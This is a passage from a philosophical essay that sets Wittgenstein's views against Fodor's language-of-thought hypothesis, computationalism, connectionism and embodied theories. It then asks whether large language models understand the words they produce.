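That wish is more reasonable when an actual machine takes the steps. A program that cancelled *s* − 3 would pass the figure of 10 tonnes on to whatever program chose the girders, and perhaps nobody would look at the equation. In his answer to Turing, Wittgenstein assumes that somebody is there to be dissatisfied. Engineers who design computers have to provide for cases in which nobody is checking. For example, they have made many processors interrupt a program that tries to divide a whole number by zero, so that the calculation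 really does jam.

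## The mind as a computer with an inner code

A processor interrupts a program at a division by zero because engineers have wired it so that a zero in a certain place triggers the interruption, not because it consults a rule. Jerry Fodor thought that human thinking also goes on without anyone inside to read the instructions. In *The Language of Thought* (1975) he argued that people think in an inner code, often called Mentalese, and that the brain works on its sentences much as a computer works on strings of symbols. Wittgenstein died 24 years before the book appeared, but many of his readers believe he had already refuted its theory. Fodor knew the *Investigations* and thought Wittgenstein had one central point backwards.

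The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives the example of believing that whales are mammals. Mentalese, the mind's inner code, has a word for whales and a word for mammals, which can combine into a sentence that means that whales are mammals. To believe this is to have the sentence in one's "belief box", a joking name for whatever role beliefs play in the mind. If someone also has the sentence that Moby Dick is a whale, the two can cause a third, that Moby Dick is a mammal. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares this code, which isn't English or any other spoken language, to the machine language of a computer.

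William of Ockham had described a mental language in about 1323, but he didn't explain what mechanism manipulates its sentences. Fodor took his explanation from Turing. Suppose a machine has a single instruction, which is to copy out the first of any two bracketed sentences joined by "and". Given "[whales are mammals] and [herrings are fish]", it writes "whales are mammals". It responds only to the brackets and the "and", yet whenever its input is true, its output is true too. Fodor thought that the brain does something like this on a huge scale, and that this is how a physical organ can reason.

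Fodor's best-known evidence is that people can think and understand endlessly many things they have never met before. Anyone who understands "Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter" also understands "Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter's daughter", and versions with still more daughters. A finite stock of words with rules for combining them would explain this. Abilities to think also come in related groups. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor contrasted this with a phrase book, from which a tourist can learn to ask for the station without learning to say anything else about stations. If thoughts are sentences made of reusable words, we should expect abilities to think to be related in this way.

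The theory doesn't require an inner sentence for every belief. Most people believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter, though few have ever considered it. Daniel Dennett gave a harder example, in which a programmer said of a rival's chess program that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". This was true and useful to know, but the program contained no line to that effect. Fodor replied that he was talking about thoughts that actually cause other thoughts or actions, and that a rule can be built into a system that never looks it up. His reply leaves much ordinary talk about belief outside the theory. An example would be the statement that Wittgenstein's teacher meant her pupil to write 1002, though she had never thought of that step.

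### Old words and new senses

The young Wittgenstein held a view quite close to Fodor's. In the *Tractatus* he wrote that a sentence "must use old expressions to communicate a new sense", and that we understand new sentences without anyone explaining them to us. He also believed that thoughts had parts. When Bertrand Russell asked him in 1919 whether a thought consisted of words, he replied that it consisted of "psychical constituents that have the same sort of relation to reality as words", though he didn't know what these constituents were.

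Raleigh takes this reply as an explicit statement of how close Wittgenstein was to the idea of a language of thought. The comparison in the *Tractatus* of a thought with a score and a gramophone record also fits this reading. Raleigh adds that the thinker needn't know the rule for getting from one of these to another. Wittgenstein compared our ignorance of how words get their meaning to our ignorance of how we produce the sounds of speech, and called everyday language "a part of the human organism".

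The *Tractatus* contains no theory of thinking as computation. A record and a musical score both have structure, but neither reasons. Wittgenstein argued that thoughts must have constituents, but he did not explain how one thought leads to another. Fodor took that explanation from Turing. The later Wittgenstein's criticisms of his own early picture therefore apply to what Fodor kept of it, but not to everything Fodor added.

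### Run, not read

In the *Blue Book* Wittgenstein asks how a man who is told to fetch a red flower knows what to bring, since he has been given only a word. We are inclined to answer that he carries a red image in his mind and compares the flowers with it. Wittgenstein grants that he might do this, but points out that if the man were told to imagine a red patch, nobody would think he first had to imagine one as a sample. Wittgenstein then suggests replacing the mental image with a painted one. A piece of red card has no more meaning on its own than the word "red", and a person can misunderstand either, so if the word needs something else to interpret it, the card does too.

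The same method works on Mentalese. If someone could write a person's inner sentences on paper, those sentences would be further marks, and we could ask how she understands them. Simon Blackburn called theories of this kind "dog-legged" because they explain words by translating them into another medium.

Laurence and Margolis (1997), in *Regress Arguments against the Language of Thought*, distinguish three forms of the objection, which concern how people learn a language, how they understand it and what gives it meaning. In each form, if Fodor explains the inner language as he explained an outer language such as English, he needs a third language, then a fourth, and so on. If he explains it in some other way, he could have explained English that way too, without an inner language.

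Fodor thought that a child learns "cat" by testing guesses about what the word applies to. She can't guess that it applies to cats unless she can already represent cats, so he concluded that she needs an inner language that she never learnt. In section 32 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein had criticised St Augustine for describing the infant as if it had come to a foreign country and already had a language, "only not this one". Fodor quoted the passage and wrote that Augustine was "precisely and demonstrably right".

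This stops the regress, but it seems to imply that newborn babies have a word for carburettors in their inner code. Fodor's view was slightly less extreme. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he agreed that people acquire the concept of a carburettor only after suitable experiences, and denied only that they learn it by forming and testing guesses. On his view, getting a concept could be more like catching a cold. Other psychologists think that children learn new concepts by analogy, or by gradual changes in a network of brain cells. If they are right, Fodor can drop the claim that the concept of a carburettor is innate and still hold that the mind has an inner code.

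Fodor's answer about understanding is better. In a simple computer, the pattern 0101 might open the circuits that send two numbers to the adder. The computer's designers built it so that the pattern has this effect, so it doesn't have to interpret 0101 first. Programmers write in languages that people find easier, and other programs translate their work into such patterns, which need no further translation. In the same way, a person thinks *in* Mentalese without hearing, reading or interpreting it. Wittgenstein himself insisted that there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation, and Fodor could say that he had found one.

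It is less clear what gives an inner symbol its meaning, since the brain had no designers. Fodor needed his causal theory of meaning to answer Kripke's kind of doubt, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that even the best such theories face serious problems nobody knows how to solve. It also points out that these theories provide most of the explanation of meaning and could apply to brain states that aren't sentences.

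Proudfoot and Copeland support this point with a dilemma. Defenders of the code usually say that an inner symbol gets its meaning from what it does in the mind. Wittgenstein had said much the same about words, but he explained their meaning by what people do with them in their lives. Proudfoot and Copeland argue that if function can explain meaning, Wittgenstein has already explained the meaning of "cat" and the inner symbol is superfluous, while if function can't explain meaning, the inner symbol has no meaning either.

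Laurence and Margolis have a good reply, which is that nobody introduced the code just to explain the meaning of English. Its defenders also want to explain how people plan, reason about situations that have never arisen and combine old ideas. They would still have these reasons for positing a code even if Wittgenstein were completely right about English. A theorist could accept that "cat" gets its meaning from its use among speakers and that an inner symbol gets its meaning from its role in the brain. So the regress objection doesn't show that the code is superfluous, but it does count against the view that finding the code would reveal what it is for a word to mean something.

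### Who does the thinking?

In "The Homunculus Fallacy" (1971), the British philosopher Anthony Kenny developed Wittgenstein's remark in section 281 that we ascribe sensations only to living human beings and what behaves like them. Kenny thought that scientists in effect put a homunculus, or little man, in the head when they apply to the brain words that belong to the whole person, as when they say that the brain looks at an image sent by the eyes. The image was supposed to help explain how people see, but something else then has to see the image.

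Kenny also distinguished containing information from knowing something. A railway timetable contains the information that a train leaves at 8.15, but it doesn't know when the train leaves. Similarly, a scientist who finds that part of the brain varies with the position of a light has shown that the brain contains information about the light's position, but not that the person knows where the light is.

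The Australian neuroscientist Max Bennett and Peter Hacker made a more general charge in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003). They objected to ascribing to the brain what can only be ascribed to the whole person, and called this the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. Francis Crick, for instance, had written that what you see is what your brain believes is there. Bennett and Hacker thought this sentence was senseless rather than false, because nothing a brain does counts as believing. Similarly, an aeroplane needs its engines to fly, but the engines themselves don't fly.

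Some words apply to both a person and a part. If a man's hand is cold, he may be cold too. So the objection can't rest on a general rule about parts, and must show that "believe" and "see" are like "fly" rather than "cold". Wittgenstein wasn't always strict about this. A hand, like a brain, is only part of a person, yet in the *Blue Book* he said that the hand does the thinking when someone writes.

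Dennett replied to Bennett and Hacker that he had long distinguished what a person does from what goes on in the person's parts. But he thought that scientists had discovered, to everyone's surprise, that parts of the brain do things very like guessing and deciding, and that this justified extending the words to them. He also answered Kenny's objection about the little man. We might explain how a program plays chess by describing one part that lists the legal moves, another that scores positions and a third that picks the highest score. None of these parts can play chess. We can divide the scorer into parts that only add and compare, and divide these into parts that only switch on or off. The parts need less intelligence at each stage, until they are simple enough to be replaced by a piece of wire.

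This removes the regress in Kenny's objection whenever scientists can carry out such a division, but it leaves open whether "guess" still means anything like what it usually does at the lower levels. Hacker was willing to let neuroscientists give old words new senses, but he complained that they then drew conclusions that follow only from the old senses. For example, they call an arrangement of cells a "map" because neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points on the skin, and then say that the brain consults its maps.

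The American philosopher John Searle objected that Bennett and Hacker had confused the grounds on which we say that someone is in pain with the pain itself. In his view, we judge by behaviour such as groaning, but the pain is a process in the brain. This is an old disagreement about criteria. Searle is surely right that a paralysed patient can be in pain without groaning, and Wittgenstein never denied it. But it doesn't follow that the brain is in pain, just as lunch being in the stomach doesn't mean that the stomach has eaten it.

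Searle, however, opposed the idea of an inner code. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he accused computational theorists of a homunculus fallacy, as he defined it. He argued that a physical process counts as handling symbols only if somebody treats it that way, and that theorists who find symbols in the brain are therefore imagining a user inside it.

Much of this does not apply to Fodor's theory. In it, a person believes that whales are mammals because a certain sentence plays a certain role in her, so Fodor doesn't need to say that her brain believes anything. The objection is stronger against his account of perception, in which the visual system draws inferences without our knowledge. Even there, he could say instead that the visual system "transforms one pattern into another" and keep the theory, though it would then sound less like an explanation of seeing.

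### A language without speakers

Wittgenstein thought of a language as something people do together, such as giving orders, telling jokes, correcting their children and asking what somebody meant. Brain cells do none of this, so perhaps an inner code isn't a language. Odell, in *Wittgenstein And Computationalism*, thinks Wittgenstein would have called an innate language a contradiction in terms. Odell compares a theorist who looks for meaning in the head with someone who takes a clock apart to find out why it is right in Washington and wrong in San Francisco, even though its mechanism is the same in both places.

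This is a fair comparison for meaning, but Fodor could drop the word "language" and lose very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia stresses that Mentalese isn't used to communicate. Two people who talk about whales have to agree roughly on what "whale" applies to, or they will misunderstand each other. Mentalese symbols don't have to meet this requirement. They have to combine in the right ways and have the right causes and effects, which are matters for psychologists to investigate.

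Wittgenstein's best-known argument about language and the mind is also less relevant than it looks. In the *Investigations* he discusses a private language, whose words refer to sensations that only the speaker can know, so nobody else could understand it. Many philosophers once thought this refuted the idea of a mental language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis* argue that it poses little threat, because a Mentalese word for whales refers to whales, which anybody can see, and a scientist with good enough instruments might one day discover which brain pattern the word is.

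The requirement of shared practices does undermine a stronger claim, that having the right sentence in one's head is enough for understanding or meaning something. Odell gives the example of an apology. A woman who has offended a powerful man may apologise out of fear, and another person may apologise out of guilt. Something in the brain must produce the words each time. But the words count as an apology only where people have the custom of apologising, and examining the brain would not reveal that custom.

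On this basis, Odell proposes that scientists study the hidden processes without which nobody could apologise or understand, while philosophers study the customs that determine what counts as apologising or understanding. Kalish and a colleague similarly argue that thinking can't be the combining of mental representations, but that cognitive scientists can still discover what makes intelligent speech possible. Fodor would have rejected this division, because he wanted to explain what thinking is and believed that people could think before they shared any customs.

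### Does Turing's work show that the mind is a computer?

These objections would matter less if Turing had already shown that the mind is a computer, and some of his readers have believed something close to this. Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote in 1990 that Turing's results imply that an ordinary computer with the right program and enough memory and time can display any systematic pattern of responses to its surroundings. Jack Copeland calls this a myth in an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the Church-Turing thesis. The argument from the thesis to the mind needs at least the following steps.

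1. A Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by rote.
2. Given a full description of a brain and of everything that reaches it, a person could in principle calculate by rote what the brain will do.
3. So a Turing machine could calculate what the brain will do.
4. If a Turing machine can calculate what something will do, that thing works by computing.
5. So the brain works by computing.

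Only line 1 is the Church-Turing thesis. It concerns clerks working with pencils, and line 2 doesn't follow from it without evidence about brains. This is because, as Turing proved in his main theorem, there are sequences of digits that no machine of his kind can compute. If a brain's responses followed such a sequence, no Turing machine could predict them all. Proudfoot and Copeland conclude that Turing gave people the means both to state the computational theory of mind and to understand how it could be false.

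Proudfoot and Copeland argue that even though a brain is finite, no table, however big, might be able to list everything it could do. A brain meets only finitely many situations in its life, but the situations it *could* meet may be endless, as English sentences are. The voltage across a cell's membrane may also take any of infinitely many values within its range. A neuroscientist might reply that random noise in the cells swamps very small differences in voltage, so a computer could ignore them. That may well be true, but this claim about cells doesn't follow from a thesis about what clerks can compute.

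The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary machine to show how machines in general differ from Turing machines. It takes one moment over its first step, half a moment over its second, a quarter over its third and so on, so it finishes infinitely many steps within two moments. To find out whether a program ever stops, the machine writes 0 on a special square and runs the program. If the program stops, the machine changes the 0 to 1. After two moments, the square shows the right answer, which no Turing machine could give for every program. The description of this machine contains no contradiction, though nobody expects to build it. Whether any real physical process can compute something that no Turing machine can is an open question in physics.

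Line 4 fails for the simpler reason that something can be predictable by computer without being a computer. Astronomers can calculate where a planet will be next year, but the planet doesn't do sums to get there, and the same might be true of a brain. To distinguish computing from merely being predictable by computer, we would need to know what it takes for a physical thing to compute, which an essay in CMS Notes' *Computing Machines and the Philosophy of Mind* describes as far from clear.

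Mechanism about the mind could be true even if the computational theory were false. If the brain were a machine whose behaviour no Turing machine could calculate, people would be machines but not computers in Turing's sense.

Shanker held that Turing missed this in his 1947 lecture and believed that his 1936 results entailed mechanism. Proudfoot and Copeland deny that he believed this, but they agree that he thought the mind was a computer. In 1948 Turing conjectured that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, was a universal machine "or something like it", but he could have believed this without thinking that he had proved it.

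A radio talk that Turing gave in 1951 supports them. He said that a computer could imitate the brain only if calculation could in principle predict the brain's behaviour. He admitted that nobody knew how to make such predictions, and mentioned the physicist Arthur Eddington's argument that quantum mechanics made them impossible. Turing plainly regarded line 2, that the brain's behaviour is predictable in this way, as an assumption. He may have been less careful four years earlier, but Shanker would need to show that he was.

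### Wittgenstein as a cognitive scientist

The American philosopher Justin Leiber argued in *An Invitation to Cognitive Science* (1991) that Wittgenstein had cleared the way for the computational theory by destroying the old belief in a soul that knows all its own states by looking inward. He also thought that Wittgenstein had given cognitive science its problems, including how people learn words, recognise faces and follow rules.

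Leiber relied on the first section of the *Investigations*, where a shopkeeper receives a slip marked "five red apples". The shopkeeper opens a drawer marked "apples", finds "red" on a colour chart and recites the numbers up to five, taking out an apple of that colour at each number. This routine looks like a program, and if the meaning of the words is their part in such a routine, a computer with an arm could master them. Leiber concluded that Wittgenstein's account of meaning leads naturally to a computational theory of mind.

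Proudfoot and Copeland reply that the shopkeeper's steps need not be steps a computer could carry out without insight, and that even if they are, jokes and condolences may not be. They add that Wittgenstein distinguishes following a rule from merely acting in accordance with it. Two men might open the same drawer and count out the same apples, but only one of them might be following the rule. To follow it, he must have been trained, belong to a community with a custom of buying and selling, and be ready to say that something was done wrongly. A program that reproduced the movements would lack all this.

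They also reverse Leiber's history. Defenders of the old idea of the soul thought of a thinker as something cut off from its body, which knows the world through inner ideas and understands words by translating them into those ideas. Most of this picture remains if "soul" is replaced with "program" and "ideas" with "representations". Proudfoot (1997), in *On Wittgenstein on Cognitive Science*, repeats the charge that Wittgenstein's criticisms of the old picture apply to much of the new one. Turing had proposed in 1948 to see what could be done with a "brain" that had almost no body, which is a narrower sort of thinker than any human being.

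The shopkeeper passage itself does not support any side. Wittgenstein imagines someone asking how the shopkeeper knows where to look up "red" and what to do with "five". He answers that he is assuming the man acts as described, and that "Explanations come to an end somewhere." Leiber thought psychologists should take over at this point. Proudfoot and Copeland agree that psychologists may do so, but deny that they would be continuing Wittgenstein's inquiry. He was asking what we count as understanding, whereas psychologists would be finding out how people manage to understand.

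They mention one remark that suits Leiber, in which Wittgenstein wrote that psychological concepts are related to those of the exact sciences as the concepts of medicine are to those of old women who nurse the sick. This could mean that our everyday words are a crude theory that science will improve on. It could also mean that a nurse who says her patient is "low today" isn't trying to do physiology, and has no reason to stop saying it when physiologists make progress.

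Proudfoot and Copeland are right on the main issue. Someone who thought it natural to suppose that no process in the brain corresponds to thinking, as Wittgenstein did in 1947, would be an unlikely founder of cognitive science. Leiber is more convincing on what Wittgenstein made possible. Wittgenstein described thinking as something people do with signs, which removed one reason for believing that no machine could think.

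### Theories without an inner code

Many scientists now doubt that the brain contains anything like Fodor's sentences, including connectionists, who model the mind as a network. Proudfoot and Copeland credit Turing with an early version of this approach. In his 1948 report, he described "unorganised machines", random networks of two-state units that a trainer could gradually organise by interfering with them. He suggested that an infant's cortex was such a machine, so his guess about the brain did not involve a ready-made code.

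Fodor and the Canadian cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that connectionist networks don't by themselves explain why people who can represent "John loves Mary" can always represent "Mary loves John" too. Someone can build a network that represents both, but can just as easily build one that represents only the first. If connectionists add reusable words to guarantee both abilities, they said, then connectionists have only described how the brain runs Mentalese.

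Connectionists such as Paul Smolensky replied that a pattern can have structure without having words as parts. For example, the pair of numbers (1, 2) could represent John and the pair (3, 1) Mary. The pattern for one loving the other could then be the sum of the two pairs, followed by the lover's pair minus the beloved's.

| Thought | Sum | Difference | Whole pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 4, 3 | −2, 1 | 4, 3, −2, 1 |
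| Mary loves John | 4, 3 | 2, −1 | 4, 3, 2, −1 |

John's numbers don't appear side by side in either pattern, but a network can recover the lover by averaging the two halves, which gives (1, 2) in the first row and (3, 1) in the second. Defenders of Mentalese disagree about whether such patterns are an alternative to it or just another way of writing it.

Wittgenstein's objection about interpretation applies to connectionist models in much the same way as to Fodor's inner code. If someone says that a woman understands "John loves Mary" because her brain produces 4, 3, −2, 1, we can ask what makes these numbers about John. The connectionist can reply, as Fodor does, that the brain runs the pattern and doesn't read it, but must still explain what gives the pattern its meaning.

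The mereological objection applies most directly to predictive theories, which describe the brain as constantly guessing what sensory signals will come next and correcting its guesses. These theories descend from the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who called perception unconscious inference. Bennett and Hacker thought scientists should not talk this way if they mean it literally. But the theorists can define their terms with numbers. If one group of cells carries the value 10 and the signal from the eye is 7, the "prediction" is 10 and the "error" is the difference of 3, which changes what the cells carry next. The description becomes confused only if someone concludes that the brain is surprised, or that we never see the world but only our brain's opinion of it.

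Embodied theories largely escape both objections. Raleigh lists Anthony Chemero, Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin among the philosophers who deny that the brain stores and processes representations. On such views, an outfielder catches a ball by running so that it seems to rise steadily, without working out where it will land. There is no inner message, so nobody has to interpret one. Hutto and Myin even make the third objection part of their theory, since they hold that thoughts with definite content come only with shared practices like language.

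Embodied theorists can't adopt all of Wittgenstein's objections. Like Fodor, they expect the skills they study to depend on the state of a person's body and brain. Wittgenstein's example of seeds that grow into different plants, though nothing in the seeds differs, is therefore as much a problem for them as for anyone who believes in an inner code.

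## Language models and the use of words

Engineers don't need a theory of how people think to build large language models. They use neural networks because these handle words well, and they train them on an enormous amount of human writing. Wittgenstein told philosophers to look at how people use words, not at what goes on in their heads. His readers now disagree about whether a program trained this way understands the words it produces.

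Training has two main stages. In the first, the network predicts each word, or part of a word, in a text from those before it. After each prediction, a program slightly adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to make the actual next word more probable. In the second stage, people rate or correct the network's answers, or a program checks them, and further adjustments make approved answers more likely. PJ Media's *AI Has Created a Crisis of Meaning* (2026) describes the result as a numerical map of words and their relationships. Current models converse on almost any subject, write computer programs, and carry out long tasks by running other programs and reading the results. Rapaport's *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) reports that people still disagree about whether these models have passed Turing's test. Those who believe the models have passed also disagree about whether this shows any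 thinking.

### The argument from use

On 29 June 1930 Wittgenstein wrote in his notebook, "Thinking is the use of symbols". *Wittgenstein and the Problem of Machine Consciousness* quotes this and a remark some pages later that thought must be "something quite pedestrian". In the *Investigations* Wittgenstein says that to understand a language is to have mastered a technique. Someone who objects that a fluent program lacks an inner act of understanding therefore seems to be looking for what he told us not to look for.

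The philosopher Reto Gubelmann developed this into an argument, which *Large Language Models and the Philosophy of Language Games* quotes. He holds that whether a being understands language depends on its competencies, which it shows by adapting to many kinds of linguistic task in many settings. He also argues that word embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent words, are a way to "register the use of words". According to Beran's *Alone Together* (2026), Gubelmann thought that language models still fell short of understanding but saw no obstacle in principle to their achieving it.

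An example with invented figures shows how numbers can represent the way words are used. Suppose a program counts how often each of three words occurs in the same sentence as "drink", as "handle" and as "bark".

| Word | With "drink" | With "handle" | With "bark" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| mug | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 0 | 8 |

We can compare two rows by multiplying them column by column, adding the products and dividing the sum by the product of the rows' lengths, where a row's length is the square root of the sum of its squares. The result is 1 if the two words appear near the same words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no neighbouring words in common. For "cup" and "mug" it is 50 ÷ (7.21 × 7.07), or about 0.98, and for "cup" and "dog" it is about 0.10. The program calculates these values without any information about what a cup is for. Language models learn their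 numbers by predicting words instead of counting them, and they adjust a word's numbers to the words around it, so "bank" gets different numbers beside "river" and beside "loan".

Wittgenstein's student Margaret Masterman, one of the five people to whom he dictated the *Blue Book*, worked on an early form of this method. She founded the Cambridge Language Research Unit in 1955. Penco (2024), in *Wittgenstein, Contexts, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes how she treated a thesaurus as a set of contexts and looked for patterns in it. She held that a word's main meanings in its most frequent contexts "together make up its Use". Researchers in her tradition later used statistical methods to find such clusters in large collections of text, and their work contributed to the first web search engines. Penco thinks that language models may have realised Masterman's idea.

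Masterman's career doesn't show that Wittgenstein would have approved. She didn't think understanding depended only on patterns in text. She believed that people can understand one another across languages because they share a stock of situations outside language. She thought people and ants don't share such a stock, partly because ants neither sleep nor dream.

### Usage and use

Beran notes the philosopher Ian Ground's suggestion that we may need to distinguish "use" from "usage". Usage can mean the record of which words people put together, while use can mean what people do with those words. Wittgenstein's builders, whose language has four words, show how different the two can be. A day's transcript might begin "slab, slab, beam, pillar". A program could learn from years of transcripts to predict the next call better than the assistant can. But the calls are orders, and the transcripts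 don't record whether anyone brings a stone.

Ordinary writing contains much more than the builders' transcripts. People write down what they do with slabs, why they want them and how annoyed they are when someone brings the wrong one. The question is whether descriptions of so many of our activities can make up for a language model not taking part in them.

In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt argues that it can do so only in part. He uses "co-text" for the text around a word and "context" for everything that bears on its meaning, including the situation, the speaker's purpose and the listener's experience. In his view, a language model has only co-text. The words alone may not settle whether "This is a very insightful paper" is praise or sarcasm.

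Durt is answering the computer scientist Christopher Manning, who argues that someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai, but learns that it is like a traditional Indian oboe, knows something about what the word means. Manning infers that understanding meaning consists of understanding connections between words, and concludes that language models learn meanings. Durt replies that the description helps us because we already understand "Indian" and "oboe". A person who knew how all the characters in a Chinese book were related, but not what any of them meant, would learn nothing about shehnais from the book.

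Durt points out that a child can learn "cat" from a single example because the furry animal is already part of her world and she already understands something of what people are doing when they talk to her. A language model has no such starting point. Durt concludes that it doesn't understand language, but he also rejects the description of language models as "stochastic parrots", which Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021. He argues that models recombine patterns from people's shared lives instead of just repeating fragments of text, and so can compensate for much missing context.

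This concession creates a difficulty for Durt. If a model can compensate for its lack of understanding in nearly every conversation, that may seem to be the kind of hidden lack Wittgenstein distrusted. Durt's best answer is that anyone can see the lack without looking inside the model. It can explain what "thirsty", "rent" and "sorry" mean, but it doesn't drink, pay a landlord or have to face the person it has offended.

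The answer works less well for activities that people carry out in writing. Suppose a programmer tells a model to repair a program that fails a test. The model changes the program, runs the test, reads the error message and repeats this until the program passes. It has then done what the order was for, much as the builder's assistant does when he brings a slab. The program was itself a text, which weakens the objection Durt would make, that the error message was only more co-text. Usage and use differ much less in programming than in apologising, so a single verdict on whether models understand language may be too crude.

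### Conversation as a setting

*Large Language Models and the Philosophy of Language Games* suggests that models can get the missing social setting from the people who talk to them. It starts from a distinction that the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars made in 1954. Some steps in a language-game go from words to words, as when someone infers "It is coloured" from "It is red". Others go from perception to words, as when someone sees a tomato and says "red". Others go from words to action, as when someone says "I'll pick that one" and picks it.

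A model that only produces text makes moves within language. Nyiri argued in 1971 that this matters less than most philosophers suppose, since a word's meaning depends on its place in "the totality of possible sentences" and not on something it stands for. But the paper still identifies a social use of words in conversations with the model. For example, a cook tastes her soup and types that it is too salty. The model suggests adding water and more vegetables, and she does. By tasting the soup and acting on the advice, she supplies the steps into and out of language. If the advice was bad, she can complain and get a better suggestion, so the construction of meaning becomes a "shared responsibility".

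This explains how a model's words can have a use, but a shop till's figures have a use too, and we don't infer that the till understands prices. A chatbot is a better candidate for understanding than a till, since it and its user can correct each other. If the cook has misread a recipe, the model may point this out and explain why. But only the cook has a soup that a mistake could spoil, and talking with her doesn't give the model preferences, a body or memories of a life of its own. The paper itself quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who called an early chatbot's conversation "bullshitting" because the program lacked all three.

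### Shanker's criticisms and trained networks

In their *Introduction* to a volume on Wittgenstein and artificial intelligence, Ball, Helliwell and Rossi (2025) call Shanker's 1998 book on the subject the last concentrated study before deep neural networks transformed the field. Shanker directed much of his criticism at programs built on explicit, hand-written rules, often in the belief that people follow similar rules unconsciously.

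Xu (2016), in *Does Wittgenstein Actually Undermine the Foundation of Artificial Intelligence?*, set out to refute Shanker's case. In Xu's account, the case rests on Wittgenstein's own statements, the role of rule-following in language-games, and an alliance between artificial intelligence and psychologism, which here means explaining rules and calculation by what goes on in people's minds. According to Penco, Xu argues that Shanker's criticisms apply to the old programs but not to networks, whose designers make no such claims about minds. Penco divides Wittgenstein's readers into antagonists of artificial intelligence, such as Shanker and the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, and compatibilists, such as Xu, and he sides with the compatibilists.

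Xu is right about psychologism, because nobody wrote the rules of English into a language model or had to claim that such rules are in our heads. Training a network is also more like teaching as Wittgenstein describes it than writing the old programs was. His pupils learn from examples and corrections, and there doesn't have to be a first word that they read. A network likewise improves by small adjustments, and its engineers could not name the first sentence it understood.

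The criticism about normativity does apply to language models, because the strengths of a network's connections cause its answers just as gears cause a mechanical adder's. When engineers talk about a network's "errors" in training, they are using the word in a technical sense. Suppose the training text includes a careless pupil's line, "25 × 20 = 490", and the network gave 500 a probability of 0.9 and 490 a probability of 0.01. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to whatever came next. The penalty here is about 4.6, whereas it would have been only about 0.1 if the pupil had written 500. Training on this line therefore makes the network more likely to repeat the pupil's mistake. A network learns to answer 500 mainly because most people write 500, even though what most people write can be wrong.

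In the second stage of training, the people who rate answers, or who write the programs that check them, supply a standard that isn't just frequency. A child also gets her standard from other people, and we say she can multiply once she applies it herself by checking her work, admitting slips and correcting other people's. Current models do much of this. Shanker could still deny that they follow rules, but he could no longer rely on a contrast with machines that merely produce results. He would have to explain why what a model does isn't really checking and correcting.

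Pelland, Trächtler and Love offer one explanation, which Beran describes. In section 143 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein distinguishes a pupil's systematic mistakes from random ones. When a child carries the wrong figure, we can see what she was trying to do because we have learnt and made mistakes in similar ways. The three argue that we can't read a model's mistakes as systematic because we don't share this background with it. This difference is real, but the strength of the argument depends on which mistakes models make and how well people learn to recognise them, both of which can change.

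Penco also stresses how differently people and networks learn. Children need little language to learn to talk, and they start with faces, feelings and things they can touch, whereas networks need vast amounts of text and start with the finished products of a civilisation. Networks also sort words into clusters that even their programmers can't grasp as we grasp our own concepts. He thinks these differences stretch our concepts of thinking and understanding almost to the point where they no longer apply. But he compares the two ways of learning to the ways birds and aeroplanes fly, which differ even though we say that both fly.

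### A robot that shares our life

If a language model falls short because it only exchanges text, an obvious remedy is to give it a body. The chapter *Between Wittgenstein and Turing* (2025) proposes that engineers model robots on enactivism, the theory that thinking consists mainly of a creature's active, bodily interaction with its surroundings. It presents this as a way to connect Turing's optimism with Wittgenstein's scepticism, since they seem to agree on how we should attribute thinking, though not on whether machines can think.

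Durt argues that sensors and motors would not help a language model, because it would only receive more data that relates to other data. The same argument would wrongly imply that people have no contact with cats, since the brain receives only nerve signals. If the reply is that the person understands, not the brain, then the question should likewise be whether the whole robot understands, not the language model inside it.

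Other critics would still exclude the robot. Dreyfus held that nobody can program the human form of life. The German philosopher Thomas Fuchs argues that robots can't share it because they have no living body. He writes that we interpret what people say against a background of birth and growth, hunger, sleep and mortality. Sunday Grève (2023), in *Artificial Forms of Life*, answers both. He reads Wittgenstein as requiring resemblance to a living human being, which something can have without being human or alive, and he argues that machines could come to share our form of life. He suspects that the requirement to be alive appeals to us largely because we are biased in favour of our own kind, though he admits that a biased view may be true.

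Fuchs's point is stronger for particular words than for thinking in general. A household robot might say it is hungry when its battery is low, slow down and look for a socket. We could easily learn to call it "hungry". But its owners could switch it off for a year and restart it unharmed, so we couldn't say that it had starved. The robot might share enough of our life to count as looking for its keys or misunderstanding a joke, but not enough to count as dreading old age.

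### How people treat chatbots

Beran tested the limits of conversation with ChatGPT using a phrase he had invented, "melancholic euphoria", for a quality he heard in some songs. He gave it an example by the band Stereolab and asked for more. An early version suggested Radiohead's "Karma Police", which struck him as almost random. Later versions made fewer odd suggestions, but the best ones were usually songs he already knew. He began to feel like the person in Wittgenstein's discussion of private language who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain sensation occurs, with nothing to settle whether he has used the sign correctly.

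Beran grants that a friend might do no better than the chatbot. But he would laugh and tease a friend who suggested the same unsuitable song, and they would keep trying. Friends trust that they are each making sense, even before they can say what they mean. When the chatbot fails, he gets bored and stops. He could prompt it to press him for a clearer description, but he compares this to buying several copies of a newspaper to check whether its report is true. He thinks a chatbot's misunderstanding breaks no trust because there was no trust between them to begin with.

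These are one man's conversations about an unusually elusive subject, and better recommendations would have removed some of his complaints. Beran doesn't offer the conversations as evidence about what chatbots can do. He says that, for now, we lack the "conceptual and imaginative resources" to take an attitude towards a soul when we deal with a chatbot.

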